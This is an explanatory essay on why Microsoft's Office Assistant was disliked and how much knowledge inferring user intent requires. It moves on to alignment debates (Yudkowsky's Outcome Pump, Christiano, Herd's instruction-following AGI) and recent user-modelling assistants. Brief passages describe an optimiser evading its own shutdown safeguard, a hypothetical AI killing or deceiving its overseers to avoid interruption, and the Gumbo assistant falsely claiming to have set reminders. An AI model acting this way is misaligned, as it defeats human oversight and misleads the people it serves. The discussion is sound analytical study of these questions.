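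Microsoft removed the Office Assistant in Office 2007. Microsoft's *Assistant Object*, a page for programmers, lists the Assistant and the Answer Wizard as "deprecated" in that release, meaning that programmers should no longer use them. According to a University of Pittsburgh guide for staff and students, the Assistant was no longer available, and Office now displayed short explanations of its functions in pop-up boxes called Super Tooltips.

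## Why users disliked the Office Assistant

Users' complaints about the Office Assistant included useless advice, bad timing, repeated offers, poor manners, the cartoon character and a feeling of losing control. Better intent inference would have fixed only some of these faults.

The available figures come mostly from students. *Anthropomorphic Agents as a UI Paradigm* (Catrambone, Stasko and Xiao, 2002) reports that of 36 undergraduates who knew the paperclip, 30 had a negative impression of it and 6 a positive one. *End-user adoption of animated interface agents in everyday work applications* (Serenko, Bontis and Detlor) surveyed 261 students who used Office at a North American university. On seven-point scales, they rated the Assistant's characters 3.34 for usefulness and 3.32 for enjoyment, and their intention to use them 3.13. These scores are a little below the midpoint of 4, so the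 typical student was unenthusiastic but not strongly hostile.

For *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, Luke Swartz combined theory with interviews of Word users and an experiment on different on-screen helpers. Swartz called the Assistant "almost a textbook case of what not to do". Swartz wanted to know whether the idea was bad or Microsoft had carried it out badly, and concluded, according to The Harvard Crimson, that both were true.

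### Useless advice

The most common complaint among the 30 critics was that the paperclip popped up with irrelevant advice. They may have objected to the irrelevance, the popping up, or both. The same three researchers later tested the two separately.

In *Be Quiet?*, Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko gave 49 undergraduates an unfamiliar text editor. It had no menus and did not respond to the mouse, so every command was a key combination. Some participants had a printed list of the commands. Others could ask a talking head in the corner of the screen, which also made unprompted suggestions to 15 of them. As in Lumière's Wizard of Oz study, the advice came from a person in another room.

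That person followed strict rules. The head could suggest a command when a participant was doing something the slow way, such as moving the cursor letter by letter to the start of a sentence, or when the next step was obvious, such as pasting after copying. It suggested each command at most once, and never one that the participant had already used or asked about.

Of the 15 people who received suggestions, 12 liked them, and the group strongly agreed that the suggestions were well timed. They finished no faster than the people with the printed list. When asked about Clippy, participants knew it and mostly called it annoying. Only 4 of the 18 people whose talking head just answered questions liked the idea of adding suggestions. Xiao and colleagues suspect that Clippy had put the others off.

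Unrequested help can therefore be welcome, at least during fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar program. The suggestions were relevant, well timed and never repeated, so the experiment does not show which of these qualities made them welcome.

A later experiment, reported in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance* (Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone, 2004), varied the quality of the help given to 51 undergraduates in five groups. Each group had a talking head that answered questions and volunteered suggestions, but some versions were designed to make some mistakes. Participants then rated the usefulness of the answers and suggestions from 1 to 7.

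| Version | Wrong answers | Irrelevant suggestions | Rating of answers | Rating of suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | None | None | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Some wrong answers | Two in five | None | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Many wrong answers | Half | None | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Irrelevant suggestions | None | Half | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Competent, plus a help screen | None | None | 6.3 | 5.0 |

People rated the head much lower when it answered half their questions wrongly. When half its suggestions were irrelevant, their ratings of the suggestions hardly changed, and they didn't find the head significantly more annoying. One participant said the usefulness "far exceeded the occasional annoyance". Xiao and colleagues concluded that people forgive a bad suggestion more readily than a bad answer because they don't expect a program to guess right every time.

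The experiment had only about ten people in each group, and their ratings varied widely, so it could easily have missed a real difference of one point. But the result is plausible because the suggestions were easy to ignore. The head spoke from its corner while people kept typing. Four participants contrasted this with Clippy, whose text boxes they had to deal with, and one complained of having to drag the paperclip away from the tools it was covering.

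A spoken suggestion that people can ignore may be worth making even if it is wrong half the time. The Assistant's tips were harder to ignore, so they needed to be right more often. Deeper inference would have led to fewer useless tips, and a less obtrusive display would have made those that remained less disruptive.

### Bad timing

A suggestion can fit the task but come at the wrong time. In the 2004 experiment, three of the groups without a help screen received only suggestions that the researchers considered relevant, but nine of the 31 people in those groups thought some were irrelevant. Four of the nine said the advice came too late, after they had done the job the long way. Three said it distracted them.

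To avoid both problems, a program would have to infer the user's focus of attention as well as their goal. A user halfway through deleting a sentence letter by letter has the same goal as one about to start, but only the user about to start can still save any effort. Lumière's designers had treated attention and timing as part of the inference problem, so a fuller version of their method might have helped.

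To infer intent better, the program would also have had to watch people closely, and they may dislike this if they notice it. Xiao and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which Rickenberg and Reeves compared two animated characters, one that monitored people as they worked and one that ignored them. People with the monitoring character were more anxious and made more mistakes, although the effect depended on their personality.

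The Assistant gave users frequent signs that it was watching. According to Hardcore Software, it sometimes blinked or appeared to take note of the work, and it could perk up when someone stopped typing. One student in the *Be Quiet?* study said it was "like a stalker". The Lumière prototype recorded more of what users did, but it ran in the background without a face that reacted to them. A program could therefore collect more evidence than the Assistant and still make people feel less observed.

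Interruptions can also help learners. COACH, a help system for people learning Lisp, predicted what they would do next and offered unrequested advice. Xiao and colleagues report that people who received this advice wrote five times as many functions as people who used the system without it, and felt more comfortable with the language. Unlike COACH's users, most people who opened Word were trying to finish a document rather than learn.

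### Repeated offers

The talking head made only one suggestion per command, which was a large advantage over the Assistant. Someone who wrote three letters a week could have seen the Assistant's letter tip about 150 times a year. Nass notes in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* that the tip kept appearing no matter how often a user had refused it. When people rephrased a question after an unhelpful answer, the Assistant often repeated that answer.

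Repeated mistakes made a difference even in the laboratory. In the 2004 experiment, the version that got 40% of questions wrong always answered correctly if the participant immediately asked again. Many participants did not realise it was making mistakes and thought they had phrased the question badly or spoken too quietly. The version that got 50% wrong could repeat its mistakes, and nearly everyone who used it complained that it was not useful.

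SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a short piece by a historian of computing, cites a remark by the Microsoft manager Chris Pratley that the Assistant was "optimized for first-time use". This is consistent with early tests being encouraging, by Microsoft's account, and users complaining later. It also limits what the talking-head experiments can show about long-term use, because each participant spent only a short session with the system.

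A simple count of refusals would have been enough to stop the letter tip, which made it the easiest cause of dislike to fix. Nass writes that stopping Clippy's annoying habits, or having it learn about its users, would have required advanced artificial intelligence. That may be true of learning a person's preferences in general, but it was not true of this tip.

### Bad manners

Nass explained the hostility more broadly, drawing on his research with Byron Reeves into how people apply social rules to computers. In an early experiment, reported in *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, people familiar with computers judged a machine's performance after hearing it praised or criticised. They considered praise more valid when it seemed to come from someone else than when the computer praised itself, as they would with a boastful person. They also treated different voices as different individuals.

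If people judge software by social rules, they will notice when it breaks them. Nass asked how the Assistant would seem as a colleague. It interrupted, ignored refusals, and never learned anyone's name or preferences, however long they worked together. *Making Agents Less Annoying* adds the example of responding to a refusal with thirty seconds of acrobatics before leaving, which would be bizarre in a person.

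In 1998 Microsoft asked Nass to show that Clippy could be improved. Nass's redesign kept Clippy's guesses the same but asked users after each suggestion whether it had been helpful. If the user clicked "no", Clippy said that it was angry too and opened an email to the manager of Microsoft's support department, complaining about the help system. After a couple of minutes it urged the user to be tougher. Nass had found in the social science literature that unpopular people can make friends by joining in blaming someone else, in this case Microsoft.

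Nass showed this version to 25 computer users and reports that all of them loved it, including people who had hated Clippy. Microsoft did not adopt it.

The test suggests that people can come to like a helper more even if its guesses don't improve. It is weak evidence for anything beyond that, because Nass describes it in a popular book, mentions no comparison group, and had advised Microsoft on the original character. The 25 users were also seeing the joke for the first time. After many unhelpful answers, they might have found the invitation to write an angry email as tiresome as the letter tip.

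### The cartoon character

Many complaints were about the paperclip itself. Sinofsky recalls in *Hardcore Software* that as soon as his team had an animated character, it was obvious that any controversy would be about the character and not the help it gave.

Experiments that vary the face and the quality of the help separately have had mixed results. In *Agents with Faces*, a master's thesis at MIT, Koda (1996) had people play poker on the web against computer opponents with realistic human faces, caricatures, a dog's face, a smiley or no face. During the game, how intelligent an opponent seemed depended on how well it played, not on how it looked. Faces made the game more engaging, but users held opposing opinions on whether software should have them.

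Catrambone and colleagues found that appearance had little effect on people's opinions of a helper. They compared an animated human face, a face that moved only its mouth, and a light bulb that showed arrows when it spoke. The 39 participants rated the three about equally on every question, although the groups were too small to rule out modest differences.

The helper's behaviour had more effect. In one task it answered questions about a text editor. In another it criticised, uninvited, the participant's packing list for a friend's trip abroad. Participants found the helper significantly more intrusive and less worthwhile in the packing task. The researchers point out that the tasks also differed in subject, so the result does not isolate the effect of unrequested advice.

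Every group in the 2004 experiment saw the same face. About half the participants liked it, and one of the others compared it to a zombie. People who thought the face was well made also tended to rate the head as friendlier and more intelligent, but the number of mistakes the head made had no significant effect on those ratings. The influence could run in either direction, since people who like a helper may also rate its face more highly.

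Other evidence suggests that giving a helper a face can make users respond worse to it. Mental Floss' *Study Investigates Why We Hate Digital Assistants Like Clippy* describes research in which several hundred students played computer puzzle games and could click an icon for help from a helper with or without human features. The students reacted worse to help from the humanised version. Interruption can't explain the difference, because they had asked for the help.

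Grocery shop customers reacted similarly to a tall grey robot with eyes and a friendly name, according to BBC Science Focus' *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant*. Many called it creepy or complained that it followed them or got in their way. Negative comments on Twitter rose most sharply after the shop held a birthday party for it.

The online history *Office Assistant* argues that the character might have backfired even if Nass and Reeves were right. If people already treat the computer as a social partner, adding a face only introduces a second character, which distracts them from the computer.

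These results suggest that the character caused less dislike than its behaviour but mattered a great deal to some people. Deeper intent inference would have made the paperclip seem cleverer if Koda's finding holds outside poker, but it would not have helped people who did not want a cartoon in their word processor.

### Control and blame

Swartz concluded that people need to feel in control of a program, and that the Assistant took this feeling away. One of the talking-head participants made the same objection, although the suggestions were all relevant. This participant thought "the whole concept is that you are controlling everything", so did not want a helper joining in even if it would be useful in the long run.

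The loss of control probably bothered experienced users most. In Serenko and colleagues' survey, the students who were keenest to try new technology enjoyed the Assistant less than the others, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers suggest that these students resented having the character forced on them or didn't need its advice. The relationship was weak, though, as keenness to try new technology and a liking for animated films together explained only about 8% of the variation in enjoyment.

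In a thesis passage reproduced in *About why people hate Clippy*, Swartz also found that beginners were somewhat confused about the Assistant's purpose and tended to ask other people for help instead of the computer. The users Microsoft most wanted to reach were therefore unlikely to try it without an introduction.

More experienced users blamed the Assistant for things it had not done, such as Word's automatic formatting. Swartz argues that they thought of a word processor as a tool, which does nothing unless someone uses it. When Word did something by itself, they looked for someone responsible, and the paperclip was the only candidate on the screen. If a user typed "1." at the start of a line and Word turned the next lines into an unwanted numbered list, the user would have another reason to dislike the Assistant.

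A clearer explanation might have prevented this, but better guesses by the Assistant could not have, because another part of the program took the unwanted action. Swartz found that labels, both what a system calls its helper and what users privately take it to be, influenced how people perceived the helper. The effects of a helper's appearance and behaviour depended partly on those labels. For example, a joke may seem friendly if the helper is labelled a companion, but it wastes time if the helper is labelled a reference tool.

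Giving people a choice is another way to restore control. In the 2004 experiment, the group that had both a help screen and the talking head averaged 519 commands to finish the editing, compared with 843 to 972 in the other groups. Three of its ten members used only the head, three used only the screen and four used both. Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement to people being able to use the kind of help they preferred, since members of this group did about equally well whichever they chose.

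Wendy Mackay's 2001 experiment compared people who received relevant suggestions about a text editor with people who received random ones, and both groups learned the same number of commands. Mackay proposed that developers worry less about making helpers intelligent and let people switch the suggestions on and off. Xiao and colleagues criticize the comparison because some of the random suggestions may have been relevant by chance.

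### People who liked it

Other people besides the six students in the 2002 study had a positive opinion of the Assistant. Pratley estimated that about half of users liked it, and Swartz found some who considered it helpful or entertaining. By 2005, Harvard students had started one Facebook group to abuse the paperclip and another to celebrate its cuteness.

Four participants in the 2004 experiment said they had come to like the Assistant after replacing the paperclip with another character. The two quoted had chosen the cat and the dog, and the one with the cat kept it "to amuse me, not to help". Sinofsky noticed similar affection on university recruiting trips in about 2002 or 2003, when students who had mocked Clippy for years began to say that they missed the dog or remembered the paperclip from a parent's computer.

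These people valued the Assistant as a pet or a memory. In their survey, Serenko and colleagues found that enjoyment and usefulness went together, so amusement may have made some people more willing to accept the Assistant's advice. But none of these fans praised it for guessing what they were doing, and more accurate guesses would probably not have won it many more fans.

### Knowing how people expect to be treated

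A program can correctly infer a user's goal and what help they need, but still offer that help inconsiderately. Suppose an employee is editing a table by hand while sharing her screen in a meeting. The program infers that a built-in command would save her ten minutes, and displays a message that she seems to be having trouble with tables. She needs the command but doesn't want her colleagues to see the message.

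*Making Agents Less Annoying* distinguishes between when people need help and when they want it. An employee may need help but not want it yet, and someone working through a formula to learn how it works may not want it at all. *Designing Agents as if People Mattered* notes that much research on software agents aimed to make them smarter, while few people studied what it would be like to use them.

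More recent complaints about software show how much of this knowledge concerns the situation rather than the task. For *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2023) asked 80 smartphone users about times when they had disliked how an automated system spoke to them. Eleven of them then collected examples from their own phones for a week and discussed them with the researchers. Participants objected to messages that nagged them, tried to make them feel guilty, fussed over them like a parent, embarrassed them in public or expressed obviously fake concern. Even friendly language could offend if it was too familiar for an app's role. The researchers asked only for bad experiences, so the study shows what kinds of offence occur but not how often.

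Before a system can interpret what a user does, it needs background knowledge of how people expect to be treated, just as it needs knowledge of spreadsheets. When someone closes a tip, for example, they may mean "not now", "never again" or "you are covering my paragraph". A program that treats all three as "not now" will make the same offer again, as the Assistant did. To tell them apart, it needs some idea of how people refuse things, including that they seldom explain why.

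A designer can supply part of this knowledge as fixed rules. Lumière's help window closed by itself when the user ignored it, and LookOut's character disappeared when told to go away. The designers already knew that people dislike helpers that won't go away, so neither system had to infer the user's feelings. Word's red line under a misspelled word follows a similar rule. SIGCIS contrasts it with Clippy because the line marks a possible mistake without interrupting the writer or insisting on a correction.

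Fixed rules would have dealt with many of the complaints about the Assistant, including the repeated offers of help, the long exits and the boxes that covered people's work. They would not have protected the employee in the meeting, because the program would have had to detect that other people could see the screen and allow for the possibility that a reminder of her inexperience might embarrass her.

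### Assistants that start from a request

Microsoft's current assistant for Office, Copilot, avoids one of Clippy's problems by having users state their goals. In Microsoft's example, a user asks Copilot to analyse sales figures, find insights that would help with business decisions and make the result visual. Copilot then chooses the formulas, adds sheets and draws the charts. According to Office Watch's *Copilot Can Now Actually Do the Work in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint*, this way of working is now the default in all three programs, and Copilot edits the file directly instead of suggesting what the user should do.

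When users ask for help, the assistant does not have to guess their goal from a greeting they have typed, and its help does not interrupt them. But designers still have to decide how much the assistant should do without checking, and how users can tell what it can do.

Those questions troubled people in a study of two similar products, Operator and Manus, which are commercial AI agents that carry out tasks for users. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed 31 people as they used the agents and thought aloud. Participants generally completed the simple tasks they were given, but had difficulty because the agents' abilities did not match their expectations. The agents also relied on users' trust without first giving them a reason for it, and did not adapt enough to the different ways people like to work with a helper.

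The study covered general-purpose agents and assigned tasks, so it can't show how office workers feel about Copilot after months of use. It also didn't test unrequested offers of help, which still annoyed people in the recent trials of programming assistants when they were badly timed. But its participants could say what they wanted in ordinary language, to software far more capable than the Office Assistant, and they still had a version of the problem Swartz had found among beginners, who were unsure what the paperclip was supposed to do.

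## How much background knowledge inferring intent requires

To interpret a particular input, a system needs background knowledge about tasks, the user and people in general. DWIM needed little more than lists of recently used names and a few facts about keyboards, but a program that helps an employee with a table while her colleagues watch would need some idea of what might embarrass her. Background knowledge comes in roughly four levels, and earlier systems failed at each of them.

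| Level | What it includes | A known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and typing habits | The words people use for things, and how they mistype them | Excel's help found nothing for "graph" because its index listed only "chart". |
| The structure of tasks | Which steps serve which goals, and in what order | RdMail could not help people who typed "kjob" to log off without leaving the mail program first. |
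| This user's skill and attention | What the person can already do, and what they are concentrating on | The Office Assistant offered the same letter wizard to beginners and to people who wrote letters every day. |
| Wider purposes and what people would mind | Why someone wants a thing done, and what they would hate to lose | In the "delete *$" story, a request to clear out backup files began erasing the whole disk. |

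Knowledge near the top of the table is easier to write down. A list of synonyms for "chart" works for millions of people and stays correct for years, whereas one person's attention can shift within a minute.

More background knowledge does not make up for missing evidence. Lumière's network could include the possibility of a phone call but could not detect that the phone had rung, and the photocopier in Suchman's study could not detect its users' conversation. A failure that seems to require a deeper understanding of people may require only an additional sensor, such as a microphone.

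### Few options and cheap mistakes

A system can manage with little knowledge if it has few options to choose from and its mistakes are cheap. Suppose a program is choosing between n equally common goals, and the user's actions are 20 times as likely under the correct goal as under any other. By Bayes' rule:

probability of the correct goal = 20 / (20 + n − 1)

| Number of goals | A system of about that size | Probability of the correct goal |
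|---|---|---|
| 2 | Allen's railway clerk | 95% |
| 40 | Lumière's Excel prototype | 34% |
| 1,000 | The Answer Wizard for Word | 2% |

The evidence is equally strong in every row. A probability of 34% would justify the small note at the edge of the screen, which needed 20%, but not the offer that covered the screen, which needed 67%. With 1,000 goals, the actions would have to be about 250 times as likely under the correct goal as under any other to justify even the note. To get evidence that strong, a program usually needs more background knowledge, such as which goals make sense for this user.

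DWIM needed no information about why a user was writing a program, because it compared a misspelled name with only a few dozen candidates and the user could undo its corrections.

But Teitelman supplied much of the knowledge that DWIM lacked. He understood programmers, and he decided which names belonged on each list and which repairs needed approval. Without such decisions, a short list of options doesn't protect users from harmful corrections. RdMail's corrector found only one match for "overwite", a command that would have destroyed the user's messages. An AI agent that accepts any request and can run almost any command has neither a short list of options nor any assurance that its mistakes will do little harm.

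### The background that nobody can list

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that programmers could never write down everything needed to understand ordinary human situations. Facts matter to people because of what they need and what they are doing at the time. A programmer could add rules for when each fact matters, but the rules would have exceptions. To recognise the exceptions, the program would need further rules, which would have exceptions too.

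Researchers tried to avoid this problem by storing a script for each familiar situation, such as a restaurant meal. A program then had to work out which script applied. To do so reliably, it would have needed a further structure covering all everyday situations, which the scripts were supposed to make unnecessary.

Winograd and Flores (1986), in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, made a similar case about language. In one example from the book, which Terry Winograd co-wrote after creating a well-known program that followed English instructions, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, because there is water in the cells of an eggplant. The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person, though it might be exactly right for someone trying to find out why the refrigerator is damp. The words of the question don't determine which answer is appropriate.

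The list of background knowledge is long, and people leave out the most important items because they seem too obvious to mention. A beginner who asks how to free some disk space, for example, does not add that they want to keep their files. Nobody can pick out in advance the items that will matter, because that depends on the situation.

The history of help systems supports this argument for hand-written knowledge. Microsoft's specialists needed a great deal of work just to list the words people might use, and Lumière's designers mostly left out common-sense knowledge about documents.

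Large language models acquire much of this background from enormous amounts of text that nobody has sorted into facts and rules, and current ones have no trouble with the question about the refrigerator. Dreyfus, Winograd and Flores were right about the limits of lists, but a system no longer needs a list to interpret most everyday requests. The training text can't supply the details of a particular situation, such as whether the person asking is thirsty or has just found a puddle under the vegetables.

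### Asking instead of knowing

People do not share a complete background either. Winograd and Flores thought that conversation works because misunderstandings are infrequent and both speakers are prepared to sort them out. A program could also sort out misunderstandings by asking questions. "Do you want some to drink?" would settle the question about the water more reliably than any amount of general knowledge could.

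A program that asks still has to choose its questions. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), AI researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to ask if someone prefers apples or oranges. The decision depends on how much the choice matters to the person, how confident the assistant is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. Christiano points out that the assistant may misjudge when it is acceptable to interrupt, and so fail to ask something it should have asked.

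As an invented example of how much knowledge this takes, suppose an agent misreads one instruction in ten, and 20 of every 1,000 instructions would do serious damage if misread. Without asking questions, the agent causes about two accidents per 1,000 instructions. Asking about every instruction would prevent them, but few people would tolerate 1,000 questions. RdMail's users had its warnings turned off over much less interruption than that. If the agent can recognise 18 of the 20 dangerous instructions and asks only about those 18, accidents fall to about one in every 5,000 instructions.

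The agent therefore needs to know only enough about what people would mind to recognize when a mistake would be serious, not exactly what the person wants. This requires much less knowledge than fully understanding people's purposes, but it is the same kind of knowledge.

Misreading an instruction and overlooking its danger are probably related, although the calculation assumes they aren't. An agent that doesn't realise a folder contains someone's only copies of family photographs is more likely to misread a request to clear it, and also more likely to see no reason to ask.

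People's answers can also be wrong. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared when people said they wanted AI to draft something with the choices they made in described situations. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it hardly affected their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the writing would take. Systems that followed the stated preferences did worse than ones that ignored them.

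This is a reason to ask about the case at hand, with a question like "Shall I draft this reply?" The answer is the kind of choice that the study treated as better evidence than people's theories about themselves. A general question like "When would you like me to draft replies?" asks for such a theory, which the study found unreliable.

### Wishes and instructions

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have had the same argument about much more powerful machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, wants to rescue their mother from a burning building. The device does not accept English, so the owner scans a photograph of her and sets it to favour outcomes that put her farther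 from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

The owner could rule out explosions, but the mother might then fall from a window and break her neck. Every exception leaves other ways to satisfy the literal request, and Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate how many because they never consider plans that would horrify them. The owner wanted the mother alive, unburned, not traumatised and still in touch with her friends, and would have accepted some harms to other people and animals but not others. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", meaning that a genie is safe only if it shares all the standards by which the wisher would judge the result.

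The Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, but its settings make any outcome in which the owner presses the button extremely unlikely. In the story, a burning beam crushes the owner before they can reach the button. Interlisp's undo command was a real safeguard because nothing in DWIM searched for ways to stop people from using it. A system that searches widely enough for the highest-scoring outcome may find a way around its own safeguards.

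Christiano separates knowing what a person wants from trying to do it, while Yudkowsky's story combines the two. He defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant that buys someone apples because it doesn't know they prefer oranges is still aligned. Knowing more about the person would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise, because it is unclear what it means for an AI to "try" and what exactly a person wants.

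In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd (2024) defends instruction-following as a target for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Herd also calls this target "do what I mean and check". The system would learn what people usually mean by their words, and its central goal would be to carry out the instructions of the people in charge of it. Nobody would have to give it a complete set of human values.

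Herd compares such a system to a good employee. When the boss wants higher sales of one product, the employee does not get them by taking customers from another product. An employee who is sure that the boss secretly needs a holiday still asks before arranging one. The employee must know a good deal about what the boss might mind, but only enough to recognize a possible objection and ask the boss about it.

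Herd's main argument is that this approach tolerates mistakes. The people in charge can stop the system, ask how it would interpret a command, and retrain it if they don't like the answer, without first having to settle what is good for humanity. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a related case for "error tolerance", arguing that safety depends less on an AI having the right long-term aims than on its motivation to reject harmful, unauthorised actions.

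A reader commenting on a later post by Herd doubted that instruction-following avoids the problem of values. The reader has a point, because a system that never misunderstood an instruction would need to understand everything that could matter to the person giving it. But the plan only requires the system to understand enough to know when to check with that person.

The difficulties Herd lists are more worrying. A system that took "follow instructions" to an extreme might kill the person who gave the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt it. It might deceive the people questioning it. Even if it worked, it would give great power to whoever was in charge. Herd relies on there being months or years between AI roughly as capable as people and AI far beyond them, so that people have time to find and correct such problems. In the later post *Problems with instruction-following as an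 alignment target*, Herd had come to think the approach was harder but more likely to be tried, and described it as the main target developers were already using.

*Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* calls an AI with good values "categorically better" than one that does what particular people intend. But it expects developers to try building the second kind because that seems easier and safer in the short term. The disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore mostly about whether people can keep correcting a system as it becomes more powerful.

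### From failed assistants to shared values

The failures of DWIM and the Office Assistant can seem to support Yudkowsky's conclusion. The argument would go as follows:

1. The early systems failed because they lacked knowledge of what people wanted.
2. Each time designers added some of this knowledge, another gap appeared, from spelling to tasks to the individual user to the user's wider purposes.
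3. The gaps will end only when a system has a complete account of what people care about.
4. A system that acts on people's intentions must therefore share their values.

The argument's first step is only partly true. Word would have annoyed far fewer letter writers if it had counted how often they refused its help, and counting refusals requires no understanding of human nature. The Assistant's unpopularity is also poor evidence about the best design of its time, because Microsoft left out so much of Lumière.

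The third step goes well beyond the evidence. The failure of a hand-built model of 40 spreadsheet problems shows that its builders included too little knowledge, but not how much they needed. A somewhat larger model might be enough, or the task might require a complete account of human life.

The last step is mistaken because predicting someone's values is different from holding them. A con artist may understand what a victim cares about better than the victim's friends do, and a devoted friend can choose a terrible present. DWIM and the Assistant had no aims that conflicted with their users' wishes, so their mistakes are evidence about how hard it is to predict what people want, which is a separate problem from making a powerful machine act on it.

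In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky rejects the reading that advanced AI would be unable to predict or understand human values. His thought experiment about genies concerns how much a system would have to value, regardless of what it could predict. It also exempts genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent", which describes every system Microsoft and Xerox built in this period. Yudkowsky's argument does not rely on the early assistants as evidence, and it would be no weaker if they had been a great success.

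### What broad knowledge adds

Newer systems start with far more knowledge, so they give a better idea of how much would be enough. The general user model that Shaikh and colleagues described in 2025 combines a language model's general knowledge with statements the system makes about one person. It looks up these statements and revises them as new evidence arrives.

In the email study, 18 participants each supplied their last 200 messages. Each participant judged 30 statements, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions, and also compared the versions' statements side by side.

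| Version | Accurate statements | Brier score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76% | 0.17 | 62% |
| Could revise statements but not search older ones | 73% | 0.36 | 46% |
| Treated each email separately | 74% | – | 42% |

The Brier score measures how well a system's confidence matches the truth. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. A system that gave every statement a 50% probability would score 0.25.

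The version that treated each email separately was about as accurate as the full system, with no significant difference. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to have come from applying the language model's general knowledge to a single message. A searchable record of the person did, however, produce statements that people preferred, and it made the system's confidence a much better guide to when it was right. Accuracy alone is a weak measure because a system can be accurate by making obvious statements.

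Shaikh and colleagues also built an assistant, Gumbo, that watches the screen and makes suggestions. It uses a version of Horvitz's expected-value calculation, with a language model estimating the values that LookOut's users could enter by hand. If p is the probability that a suggestion is useful, B its benefit, F the cost of an unwanted suggestion and M the cost of failing to make a useful one, Gumbo should make the suggestion when:

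p × B − (1 − p) × F > −p × M

Solving for p gives a threshold of F / (B + M + F), which is Horvitz's formula with the penalty for a missed suggestion added to the benefit. The formula still let through too many suggestions because it applied to each one separately, so the researchers limited Gumbo to one a minute.

Five people used Gumbo for five days, and on the first day it only observed. They rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. It planned one person's house move by working back from the moving date, taking into account the budget and messages with a roommate that were partly in another language. Gumbo had recorded that another participant enjoyed planning trips, so it suggested only a few changes to a honeymoon schedule, although nobody had programmed it with the idea that people might not want help with a chore they enjoy.

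The researchers discussed Gumbo's practical failures under the heading "From General User Models to General Clippy Models?" About 21% of its suggestions were on the right track but went wrong when it tried to carry them out, and it claimed to have set reminders when it had no means of doing so. More capable agents would avoid many of these mistakes. Gumbo also offered to do things that people were just finishing or had already done.

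It also misjudged what people would mind it recording. It stored inferences about sensitive topics that one participant had discussed with other people, treating those discussions as a sign that recording was acceptable. In the email study, participants flagged 7 of the full system's 180 statements as privacy violations, even though a separate module was supposed to filter these out.

The Gumbo study was very small, and its participants were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances. It had no comparison group using an assistant without a user model. The study shows that broad knowledge can produce help that Lumière could not have offered, but not how often this would happen for the general public.

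A system can also identify someone's purposes but misjudge how much each one matters to them. Zhao and colleagues' system inferred that a participant's habit of cooking with friends was in tension with research work, and treated this as a problem. The participant agreed that there was a tension but didn't think it was bad. An assistant that acted on that inference might have cut into the dinners to protect time for research.

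Knowledge of the individual matters more when the task is to predict behaviour. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used a month of phone screenshots from 20 people, covering about 1,800 hours. Its system, LongNAP, predicted a person's next eight actions from their last 16. Another AI model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for similarity to what the person did next.

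Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash scored an average of 0.26 without any personal history and 0.27 when it could look up similar past actions. LongNAP, a much smaller model that the researchers trained separately on two weeks of each person's behaviour, averaged 0.38. Only 17% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, the researchers' threshold for being well aligned with what happened. The share was 26% among the tenth of cases where LongNAP was most confident.

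These numbers partly reflect how many things a person can do next with a phone. Better prediction would not solve the whole problem. One of the researchers' examples is a user who snoozes an alarm three times. A system could correctly predict a fourth snooze without any information about whether the user would be grateful for the extra sleep or furious about missing a train.

*GUIDE* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that assist people with software, separately tests whether a model can identify the user's immediate goal, whether it can tell if the user needs help, and whether it can determine what the help should be. It labels 66% of its examples as moments when the user needs help. Such moments are probably much rarer in ordinary work, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still interrupt people far too often.

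Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, focused on when people want help. Their assistant, Coco, builds on the general user model and learns from how people respond to its offers. They first tested it on recorded computer tasks, with an AI model playing four kinds of user, from one who wanted as much automation as possible to one who wanted help only when stuck. They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the assistant catches most of the moments when help is wanted and makes few unwelcome offers.

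| What the program had to go on | F1 score, across three language models |
|---|---|
| General knowledge only | 0.12–0.19 |
| The exact description used to simulate the user | 0.27–0.39 |
| Feedback from the user (best method for each model) | 0.35–0.48 |

When the programs had only general knowledge, they rarely offered help and missed more than 80% of the moments when the simulated users wanted it. They did better with an accurate description of the user, and better still with feedback.

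With this improvement, the false-alarm rate of the best-scoring language model rose from 5% to 25%. The users were also simulated by an AI, and another AI may learn to predict when simulated users want help more easily than when real people do.

Ten people then used Coco on their own computers for a week. Its average F1 score rose from 0.20 to 0.52, and six participants who had received no useful suggestions on the first day began to receive some. The researchers counted a missed opportunity only when someone asked for help, so the score leaves out times when participants wanted help but did not ask. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from participants getting used to Coco.

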